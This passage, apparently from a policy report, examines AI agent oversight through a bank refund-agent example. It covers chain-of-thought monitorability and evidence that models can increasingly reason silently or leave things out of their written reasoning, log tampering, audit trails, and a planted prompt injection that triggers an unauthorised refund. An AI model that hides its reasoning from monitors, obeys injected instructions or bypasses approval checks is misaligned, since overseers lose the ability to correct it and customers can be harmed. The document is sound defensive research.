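Staufer and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their list of agents with no documented safeguards could help attackers find weak targets. They published it anyway because they had used only public information and judged that the benefits for governance outweighed the risk.

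Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that only qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations, should have access to two of the most sensitive items: a model's basic design and the raw text of its reasoning. Competitors could use either to build their own models, and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

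In a pilot assessment covering February and March 2026, AI developers let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine internal models and their raw reasoning under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has since said that it may grant access to raw reasoning where an assessment justifies it. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to share design details highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such details could easily leak.

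A bank could divide its disclosures in much the same way. It could tell customers that an AI system decides small refunds and how to get a person to reconsider a refusal. It could give the supervisor, in confidence, the exact limit, the fraud checks, the vendor's test results and a list of past failures. The supervisor would then have most of the information listed in the table above as known only to the bank and the vendor.

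Confidential disclosure has drawbacks. A supervisor who receives 500 files and reads ten learns little, and the public can't tell how many were read. Other banks considering the same agent learn nothing. The vendor also avoids embarrassment, and the risk of it is one of the main reasons to make companies publish. Davies and Bearman hope that published measurements would deter developers from letting their models become harder to oversee, though they concede that embarrassment may not be enough.

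Their solution is to publish the scores and let qualified outsiders check them against the raw material. This seems better than choosing between publishing everything and keeping everything private. The refund agent's vendor could publish the share of test claims that the agent wrongly paid or refused, and show the claims only to the supervisor. Buyers could then compare vendors without fraudsters learning which claims the agent wrongly pays. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for publishing less than this, because a competitor gains very little from learning whether anyone tested the agent, who did it and how often it failed.

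### The reasoning an agent writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, can show a reviewer things that a list of actions can't.

Suppose the refund agent receives two claims, each from a customer whom a shop charged $140 twice within an hour. The agent takes the same steps for both claims and pays them. For the first, it writes that the two charges had the same receipt number. For the second, it writes that the customer might have bought two items but had threatened to complain, so a refund was simplest. The second payment deserves another look, but a reviewer who saw only the agent's steps would have no reason to pick it out.

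OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring an agent's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The benefit probably varies with the task. An employee can check a disputed charge against the account without reading the agent's reasoning. Judging whether an agent gave a sensible answer to a vague request is much harder from the outside, so the reasoning should help more there.

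Many outsiders can't read an agent's full reasoning. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index showed both their reasoning and detailed steps. Another six showed only a summary of the reasoning, without detailed steps, so readers can't tell what was left out.

### Does the text explain the action?

Even the full text may not reflect what produced the decision. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen and a different kind of test for each.

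| Problem | How testers look for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification | Add a detail that changes the decision, such as the customer's premium status, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write in order to work out the answer, but the words don't describe the working | Alter part of the reasoning and see whether the result changes as it should |
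| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse |

No single test detects all three. The tests measure a model's behavior over many trials, so nobody can tell from a good score why the agent paid one particular $900 refund.

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, reviewers need monitorability rather than fully faithful reasoning. Monitorability is the degree to which they can identify something about an action, such as whether it will cause harm. If a certain kind of sentence tends to appear when the agent is about to pay a bad claim, it is a useful warning even if it isn't the real cause of the payment.

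That is convincing for a bank that wants to catch bad payments, but less so for a customer who wants the actual reason the bank refused an overdraft. The same text may be good enough for deciding which claims need review and still be poor evidence of why the agent did what it did. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that we shouldn't give up accountability for advances in capability.

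An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If the agent writes that it is paying a claim to avoid a complaint, a reviewer has good reason to investigate. The reviewer learns much less from a flawless justification, because an agent that had already made up its mind would also write one.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* warns that if developers reward a model for the content of its reasoning, the reasoning may become a less faithful account of how the model reaches decisions. Rewarding only the final answers can also put some pressure on the reasoning, because the same parts of the model may produce both. On the other hand, the paper notes that supervising the reasoning could teach a model to reason more safely. Regulators should be careful about requiring agents to give acceptable explanations, because such a rule could push developers to train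 for explanations that sound acceptable.

### Less of it is visible

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, has found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It published the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

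*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and settling a refund claim is a different task from solving a mathematics problem. But an employee could probably settle a simple claim in a few minutes, so an agent built on such a model may be able to settle one without writing anything down.

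AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models leave such things out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

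The change has been quick. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, it reported that Astra had substantially more control over its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. But Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic reported only a slight increase in control for one of its models, and Google DeepMind reported none for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

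OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for causes of changes in monitorability at each stage of a model's development. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they control what they write.

| Stage or choice | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Initial training that makes the model better at predicting text | Reasoning without writing |
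| Some changes to the model's design | Reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results | Control over the written reasoning |
| Training on text that other models wrote | Control over the written reasoning |

The first row is the most troubling, because better text prediction is a large part of what makes models more capable. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They rightly call both measurements imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks every leading AI company to publish the figures that OpenAI has published.

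Developers may be able to counteract the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. An invented justification can also be informative about the answer, so this training may help a bank catch bad payments more than it helps a customer learn the real reason for a refusal. However, Bakker and Anwar also report that in models without degraded reasoning, the training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which somewhat weakens that concern.

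### What developers have disclosed since the Index

Since the Index, most new disclosure relevant to oversight has concerned this written reasoning. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data that OpenAI uses to measure monitorability, along with code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so outsiders can now run many of the same tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models, but released the model anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

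Davies and Bearman used five indicators to check what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three companies fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Each company only partially reported on the other four indicators, which include readability and faithfulness. The companies mostly ran their own tests, using their own methods, so the results are hard to compare.

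This is progress, but it comes from three companies and concerns their models. The largest gaps in the Index were in the business platforms that other companies build with those models. A bank choosing a refund agent can now learn a fair amount about how readable the underlying model's reasoning is, but it may find nothing on how often the agent pays the wrong claim.

The bank would be taking a risk if it put its agent in a lower tier on the grounds that employees can read the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 40 claims a year, and reviewers who read its reasoning catch 32 of them. The vendor then switches to a newer model that makes just as many mistakes but writes down less of its reasoning, and the reviewers catch 16. The bank's figures now show half as many errors, and a manager could easily take this as a reason to raise the $200 limit. To find out whether errors had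 really fallen, the bank would have to check a random sample of claims against its own records, without relying on the agent's account of them.

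## What must an audit trail record?

An audit trail must let someone who wasn't there establish what an agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. It must also give that person a reason to trust the record. Many logs fall short, often because engineers designed them to find software faults. Even a log of every payment the refund agent has made may not be enough for an auditor to tell whether the agent broke the $200 rule.

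### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c the circumstances, ν the finding (the agent complied with a rule or violated it), r whoever was responsible, and σ the protection against changes to the record. Each part depends on a separate condition with its own metrics.

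A $900 refund can illustrate them. Suppose the agent handles the claim in seven steps, and its log contains four.

| Step | Phase | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer's account | Investigation | Yes |
| 2. Query the outside service | Investigation | Yes |
| 3. Try to pay $900; the payment software blocks it | Blocked attempt | No |
| 4. Ask an employee for approval | Approval | No |
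| 5. Receive the employee's approval | Approval | No |
| 6. Pay $900 | Payment | Yes |
| 7. Email the customer | Notification | Yes |

For each recorded step, the log keeps the time and the name of the tool but omits the inputs and the result. The bank's four rules require the agent to get approval before paying more than $200, email only the customer concerned, query the outside service before paying, and email the customer within a day of paying. An auditor can use the log to check only the last two rules, because it doesn't include approvals or email addresses.

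| Condition | Metric | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | ACR = recorded actions ÷ relevant actions | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 |
| | RF = average share of the necessary details kept, over the recorded actions | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Coverage of the whole run | LPC = visible phases ÷ all phases | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| | GB = total length of the missing phases | 1 + 2 = 3 steps |
| Checkable policy | SPDR = rules the record can settle ÷ all rules | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
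| Attributable responsibility | AC = actions with a complete chain of responsibility ÷ relevant actions | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 |
| Trustworthy evidence | IS, from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash-chained) to 3 (signed) | 0 |

The attribution score is 3 out of 7. Reading the account, querying the service and emailing the customer count as attributed because they needed no approval, so knowing which agent acted is enough. The payment needed approval, and the log doesn't identify the employee who gave it. Without records of the blocked attempt and the approval, an auditor also can't tell whether the agent got permission for the $900 payment or bypassed the block.

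Nian and colleagues call a run auditable only if each of these metrics meets its own threshold, a rule much like the floors that Hsu and colleagues set for reliability. Nian and colleagues let each deployment set its own thresholds and offer no evidence on how high they should be.

The metrics are also harder to use than the example suggests. Nobody can calculate ACR from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions are missing. The bank would have to measure ACR in test runs where every step is known, or compare the log with other systems' records. Phases raise a similar difficulty, which Nian and colleagues acknowledge. A missing approval phase could mean that no one gave approval or that the software failed to record it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell these apart.

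### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Checking a rule against a record can have three results in this framework: comply, violate, or undecidable, written ⊥. Nian and colleagues prove a simple result about the third. Let F be the set of details that a rule requires. If any detail in F is absent from every entry that could bear on the rule, the result is ⊥. For the rule that refunds above $200 need prior approval,

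F = {amount, payment time, approval, approval time}

Suppose the log records the amount and time of ten million payments but has no approval field. An auditor can decide whether the agent complied only if every detail in F appears somewhere in the relevant entries, and approval appears in none of them. Storing another ten million payments without that field wouldn't help. If no trace of the approval information survives, nobody can restore it later, though investigators can sometimes work out which agent wrote a surviving text from the text itself.

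The formal statement omits one exception. If a complete log shows no refund over $200, the agent can't have broken the rule, so the approval field is unnecessary. But if the log shows even one larger refund, such as $900, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule without that field.

The rule requires *prior* approval, so the auditor needs to know when the employee approved the payment and when the agent sent it. The record must also show that the approval was for that payment. If an employee approves $900 for one customer and the agent sends $900 to another, a field that reads only "approved: yes" would hide the error.

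*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, gives a constructed example about email. A firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment, using a server that issues permissions. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server had no matching permission. If the server's records were complete, the email broke the rule. In the bank's case, an entry in the approval system would be much better evidence than the agent's note that somebody had agreed.

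Zhao also extends the method from single actions to general claims. Before looking at any records, the parties should agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One unapproved $900 refund can then disprove the bank's claim that employees approved every large refund in March. The log alone can't confirm the claim, because the agent could have paid an unapproved large refund and left it out. An auditor who has only the log couldn't distinguish this from a month in which every large refund was approved, so a verdict of "supported" would sometimes be wrong.

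A record should also show that the bank applied its rules at the right moment. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) wants an auditor to be able to tell, for every recorded action, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what it found and how it responded. For the $900 refund, the record would include the blocked attempt in step 3 as well as the eventual payment.

All this works only for what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "Get approval above $200". No extra field would let a machine check a rule like "Refuse a claim only if it is unfounded". An audit trail could therefore protect the bank's money very well and still be of limited use to a customer whose valid claim the agent refused.

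### How a hash chain reveals changes

Even a log with every necessary field is poor evidence if someone can quietly edit it. The usual protection relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

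hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry. Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones below.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 10:02, agent requests approval for a $900 refund | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) = 7c1 |
| e₂ | 10:05, employee 17 approves it | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) = e40 |
| e₃ | 10:06, payment system pays $900 | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) = 2b9 |

The starting value, h₀, is fixed. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

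Suppose a manager later changes "employee 17" to "employee 23". The altered entry gives 95a instead of e40, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at the second entry. If the manager replaces h₂ with 95a, the mismatch moves to the third entry.

A manager who controls the whole log can recalculate h₃ as well, and the false chain will be consistent. Digital signatures make this harder. The system that writes the log signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The manager then needs the private key to forge an entry.

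An outside anchor protects the log even from someone who has that key. Suppose the bank sends h₃ to its supervisor at 10:10. If the manager later rewrites the log, the new chain will end with a value that doesn't match the supervisor's 2b9. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions also relies on an outside anchor to detect a rewrite of the whole table.

An anchor also reveals deletions from the end of a log. Removing e₃ leaves a valid two-entry chain, but the supervisor's copy of h₃ would show that an entry was missing. In a test for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the checks caught changed entries and forged signatures but missed deletions at the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Entries written since the last anchor are still exposed to tampering, so more frequent anchoring leaves fewer entries at risk.

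The added time, storage and expense are small. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that combines events into batches and publishes one fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain. With batches of 100, an auditor can check that an event belongs to a batch using about seven other fingerprints, without seeing the other 99 events. The system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If the refund agent handled 20,000 claims a year with eight events each, the bank would need about 82 megabytes of extra storage a year and would pay $3.68 to publish the fingerprints.

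Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A bank and its supervisor probably don't need a blockchain.

### What an intact chain can't show

A hash chain protects entries after someone has written them. It doesn't reveal events that nobody recorded, or false entries by someone with a valid key. If the refund agent pays $900 and writes nothing, there is no entry to protect. If it falsely records that employee 17 approved the payment, the chain will protect that entry like any other.

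Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the agent's harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. They then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, and found that in 19 of 28 runs its records omitted tool calls the model had made. When the model made several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection, leaving a log that looked orderly.

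Careful reading is a weak defence against tampering. Dai and colleagues made small, plausible changes to 115 records and asked AI models and human readers whether each copy was authentic. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Three human readers, judging by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

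Comparing the agent's log with a separate record worked much better. The researchers' own software, running outside the harness, logged the traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. An event that appeared only in this outside record suggested an omission, and one that appeared only in the agent's log suggested an invention. On runs with a third company's model, for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

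The comparison needs some tuning, because it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in an earlier set when it used only the exemptions named beforehand. The tasks were also coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the outside recorder is honest.

A bank already has several systems outside its refund agent that record what the agent does. The payment system records what money moved, the mail server records which emails left, and the approval system records who signed in. If the agent's log lists 412 refunds and the payment system lists 413, an auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. Payments and log entries should match one to one, or a duplicate refund could be matched to the original's entry. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when an adversary got all 35 of its copied sentences past their checks. After a small repair, a stricter version that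 allowed each sentence to match only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

These findings weaken the four-level integrity scale that Nian and colleagues propose. A log that the agent writes and signs would earn the top grade, though it might omit a payment that an unsigned bank statement shows. Zhao's approach is better because it treats integrity and completeness as separate questions. A bank that can make only one improvement should probably compare the log with its payment records.

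### How close are existing systems?

*Auditable Agents* reports a security scan of six open-source agent projects. The scanner, built by members of the group behind the paper, found 617 possible problems and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted input from the model without checking it.

The researchers call this a proxy for poor auditability because insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure whether the logs contained approvals or whether an auditor could check a rule. The number of findings should also be treated with caution, since only 134 of the 617 were in the tool's highest confidence category. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, a personal assistant, it automatically classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

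Dai and colleagues examined auditability more directly. They checked sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code, and two models from different companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Neither study shows what large companies have built around such software, and a bank's internal systems may keep better records.

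Better records need not slow agents down much. Aegis, which members of Nian's group also built, intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It can allow a call, block it or send it to a person, and it signs and hash-chains a record of each decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a customer wouldn't notice the difference.

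Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is encouraging, but with only 48 cases, the true miss rate for similar attacks could still be about 7%, and real attackers would adapt. If the refund agent made four tool calls for each of 20,000 claims, a 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce 960 unnecessary stops a year.

Aegis records the agent that made a call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their evidence, mostly from tools they built themselves, shows that several parts of such an audit are feasible.

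### Log formats leave out important details

A common format would let a supervisor compare agents from different vendors. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing one. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for events such as creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool. Greptime (2026) reports that the conventions were still in development in May, so field names may change.

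The conventions' default settings suit engineers better than auditors. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists the core fields as the type of operation, the model and its provider, and the amount of text processed. Companies have to turn on recording for prompts and responses separately because these often contain personal data. A bank that adopted the conventions could still lack a field for recording approvals.

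*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for audits. It is an unfinished draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Every entry has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome, and the fingerprint of the previous entry. Another field records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

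That field is useful because an entry written after a payment can't show that a check happened first. For systems in the EU's high-risk class, Sharif requires an entry before any action that moves money and expects another afterwards. The refund agent is probably outside that class, but a bank using the format should still apply the rule to payments.

To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores a hash of each tool's inputs instead of the inputs themselves. An auditor therefore can't read the amount of a refund from the log, and can't check whether the agent followed the $200 rule unless the bank keeps the original inputs elsewhere. If it does, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them.

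Hashing also hides predictable information poorly. There are only 20,000 possible amounts from one cent to $200, so someone who knew the other inputs to a payment could hash them with each amount and see which result matched.

Other proposals differ on who should keep the record. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) assigns it to an independent custodian. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. According to Zhao, another draft requires a record of the action requested but not of details such as the recipient. Formal standards from international and European bodies were still awaiting approval in September. A bank that buys an agent now should therefore specify in the contract the fields it needs, rather than assume that a standard format includes them.

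### Several companies hold the evidence

No single company necessarily has the full record of a refund.

| Holder | What its records may show |
|---|---|
| AI company | The model version, and what the model received and returned |
| Vendor | Tool calls, retries and blocked attempts |
| Bank | Approvals, payments, emails and permissions |
| Outside service | What the agent asked about the charge, and the reply |

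These records are much easier to combine if every system attaches the same claim number. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an email has no such identifier and the permission server has lost an hour of records, so the correct verdict is that the case is undecidable. The missing permission doesn't prove a violation, although losing the records is itself a failing.

A draft IETF architecture would have each party generate its own records and pass along enough context to link them. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that when one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent's record should include a fingerprint of the first agent's log entry. According to Nian and colleagues, it is still an open problem how companies that each hold partial records could reach a joint verdict without giving all the records to one company.

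Access to records matters as much as their format. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own records exactly. A bank can do the same only if its provider keeps copies and the contract gives the bank access to them. Retention periods also need to match, because a rule can be checked only while every record it depends on still exists. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the bank keeps its own for six months, and a customer complains after three, the bank can show that it paid or refused the claim but may no longer know which checks the agent tried first.

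### Privacy and retention

Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for twelve months, twice the EU's minimum, and those of other systems for six. Longer retention helps with late complaints, but it exposes more personal data if someone steals the logs.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, can also give people a right to have their data erased, which complicates keeping a log designed to reveal deletions. Under Sharif's draft, the bank would replace the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its place in the chain and records its original fingerprint and the reason for deletion, so later entries can still be checked. An auditor can see that somebody deleted an entry, but must trust the stated reason unless other evidence supports it.

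*aiAuthZ* has a neater method, which stores the sensitive content separately in encrypted form and keeps fingerprints and decisions in the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, leaves the chain intact and adds an entry recording the erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, so the bank could let an auditor read three disputed refunds out of a thousand without opening the rest. This depends on the bank's cooperation, because anyone with the key for a whole batch can derive the key for every event in it.

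Neither method removes the conflict. If the bank erases the identity of the employee who approved a refund, the chain may still show that someone approved it, but nobody can check whether that person had the authority. The bank should therefore decide in advance which facts its rules require and separate them from the rest. An amount, an employee code and an approval time may be enough, without the customer's whole message. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

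The permanent record can omit the agent's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because it varies between models and may contain private or commercially sensitive material. A bank that uses the reasoning to find suspicious claims could keep it separately for a shorter time.

### Which fields does each tier need?

The decidability result suggests that the bank can choose fields by listing the rules attached to a tier and recording the facts needed to check each one. It can start from published lists. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that calls for the agent's identity, the human authoriser, the type of data, the operation, the result of the policy check and a tamper-evident timestamp. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, would also record whose authority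 the agent used, for what task, through which delegation chain and under what limits.

Applied to three tiers, this approach might give the following requirements. Each column adds to the one before it.

| | Low, such as a meeting scheduler | Medium | High, such as the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Time, agent, model version, tool, result | Exact inputs, type of data, blocked attempts and retries | Entries both before and after consequential actions |
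| Rules | Permissions in force | Rule, its version and the result of each check | Exact amount and recipient that the approver accepted |
| Responsibility | The agent's owner | Who requested the task | The individual approver and the full delegation chain |
| Second record | None | Regular comparison of a sample | Comparison of every consequential action |
| Protection | Append-only log | Hash chain | Signatures and an outside anchor |
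| Retention | Until the next tier review | At least six months | As long as someone can dispute the action |

An agent's risk tier alone shouldn't determine every field in its audit trail. In the TrustX framework, a chatbot that reads account balances can be in the same top tier as the refund agent, but it makes no payments, so fields for payment approvals would always be empty. It does need a reliable record of whose balance it read and for whom. The agent's rules are a better guide to which facts to record, and the tier is more useful for deciding how much effort should go into protecting and cross-checking them.

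Zhao suggests a test that a bank could adapt before relying on its log. The bank would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then remove fields or whole entries and see whether an auditor still reached the right verdict, which would sometimes be "undecidable". Zhao hasn't yet run this test, but a bank could start by planting a handful of unapproved $900 refunds in a test system without telling the auditor which ones they are.

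## Can an action be traced to whoever authorised it?

A log normally shows which account carried out an action, but often not who authorised it, because one agent can pass a task to another without passing on proof of who gave permission. To trace an action fully, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, and with what permission.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming an identity and authorisation as determining what that identity may do. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, may establish only the identity. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular request.

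### How a refund loses its approver

Suppose the bank splits its refund agent into an orchestrating agent that handles each claim and a sub-agent that makes the payments. A customer asks for a $900 refund, which is above the $200 limit, so employee 17 has to approve it.

| Step | Credential used | What the receiving system records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer signs in and makes a claim | Customer's login | The customer, the shop and the amount |
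| 2. Employee 17 approves the refund | Employee's login | Employee 17, the claim and $900 |
| 3. The orchestrator tells the sub-agent to pay | Orchestrator's key | The orchestrator, an account number and $900 |
| 4. The sub-agent calls the payment tool | Sub-agent's key | The sub-agent, an account number and $900 |

Every credential is genuine, and every system has identified its caller correctly. But the payment record names only the sub-agent. Employee 17's approval is in a different system, and nothing in steps 3 and 4 refers to it. The payment record would look the same if the orchestrator had skipped step 2.

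The payment tool might not have stopped that payment either. If the sub-agent's key allows payments of up to $5,000, the tool checks the $900 against that limit and pays. Besanson calls this failure authority escalation. The tool applies the sub-agent's permissions instead of those of the whole chain. A related failure, constraint laundering, occurs when an agent bound by a rule hands the work to one that isn't. In longer chains, each action may have a named agent, but its connection to the person who started the chain may become too obscure to follow.

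An unbroken chain can also mislead. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the outside service's reply, telling the agent to refund another $190. The amount is below the limit, every credential is valid, and the chain leads back to a real customer with a real claim. But nobody at the bank decided to make the second payment, and the customer never asked for it. Surapani and colleagues would therefore track where the content behind an action came from as well as who passed authority to whom.

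### Labels for agents

Much of the current work on identifying agents builds on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposes agent identifiers. These indicate that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which one. An identifier could be a watermark on an image or a line of text in the header of a request to another company's software.

A designer has to choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent. A customer who gets an email from the refund agent may only need to know that an AI system wrote it, but a call to the payment tool has to identify the particular agent making it.

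Chan and colleagues would link an agent's identifier to an "agent card" containing further information. The card could include the underlying system's test results and past incidents, and the tools, permissions and goal of the particular copy in use. It could also name the user, the developers and the company running the agent. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier on its transactions to find its card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

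*Visibility into AI Agents* pairs identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs, because an identifier alone can't show what an agent did. Chan and other researchers later discussed the subject in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

A plain label is also weak evidence of identity, since any program can copy a line of text. South and colleagues consider such labels inadequate for security, and Chan and colleagues say that unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of where an agent came from. They also warn that there is no way to determine when an agent has created a sub-agent, so an agent's card may omit some of the software that does its work.

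### Signed permission

South and colleagues add proof of permission. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets people give one online service limited access to their data on another, such as letting a calendar read their flight bookings. The design also uses OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people sign in through an identity provider such as Google.

The person signs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token that authorises the agent to act on their behalf. When the agent contacts a service, the service checks three tokens before granting access.

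| Token | What it contains | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the person | The provider authenticated this person | Whether the person wanted this action |
| Agent ID token | An identifier, perhaps with the agent's capabilities and limits | Which registered agent this is | Whether the agent behaves as described |
| Delegation token | The permission, its limits and an expiry date | Someone with the person's signing key gave this agent this permission | Whether the agent is using it as the person intended |

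The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens, for example their hashes. If a thief attaches it to a different agent's ID token, the references no longer match and the service can refuse the request.

In the $900 case, employee 17 could sign a token that allows one payment of $900 on this claim within the next hour. The payment tool would check the token before paying, and the payment record would then link the payment directly to the employee.

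The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. South and colleagues don't trust a language model to apply an instruction such as "don't touch sensitive data", because its meaning depends on context and an attacker may manipulate the model. They suggest that a model could translate the instruction into exact permissions for a person to review. The reviewer may still miss a mistake, especially if the list of permissions is long.

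### Passing permission along a chain

OAuth wasn't designed for chains of agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one client to one service. But agents may act hours after consent and call several services in turn. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token, so that its actions look like the person's, or give it a permanent key with broad access. Both approaches remove the accountability that made OAuth useful.

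*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require systems to check the entire delegation chain. No agent could pass on more permission than it had received. Besanson states the same principle as a formula:

authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person or organisation at the start of the chain, p₁ to pₖ are the agents that follow, and ∩ means the permissions they have in common. Adding an agent can reduce the authority but never increase it.

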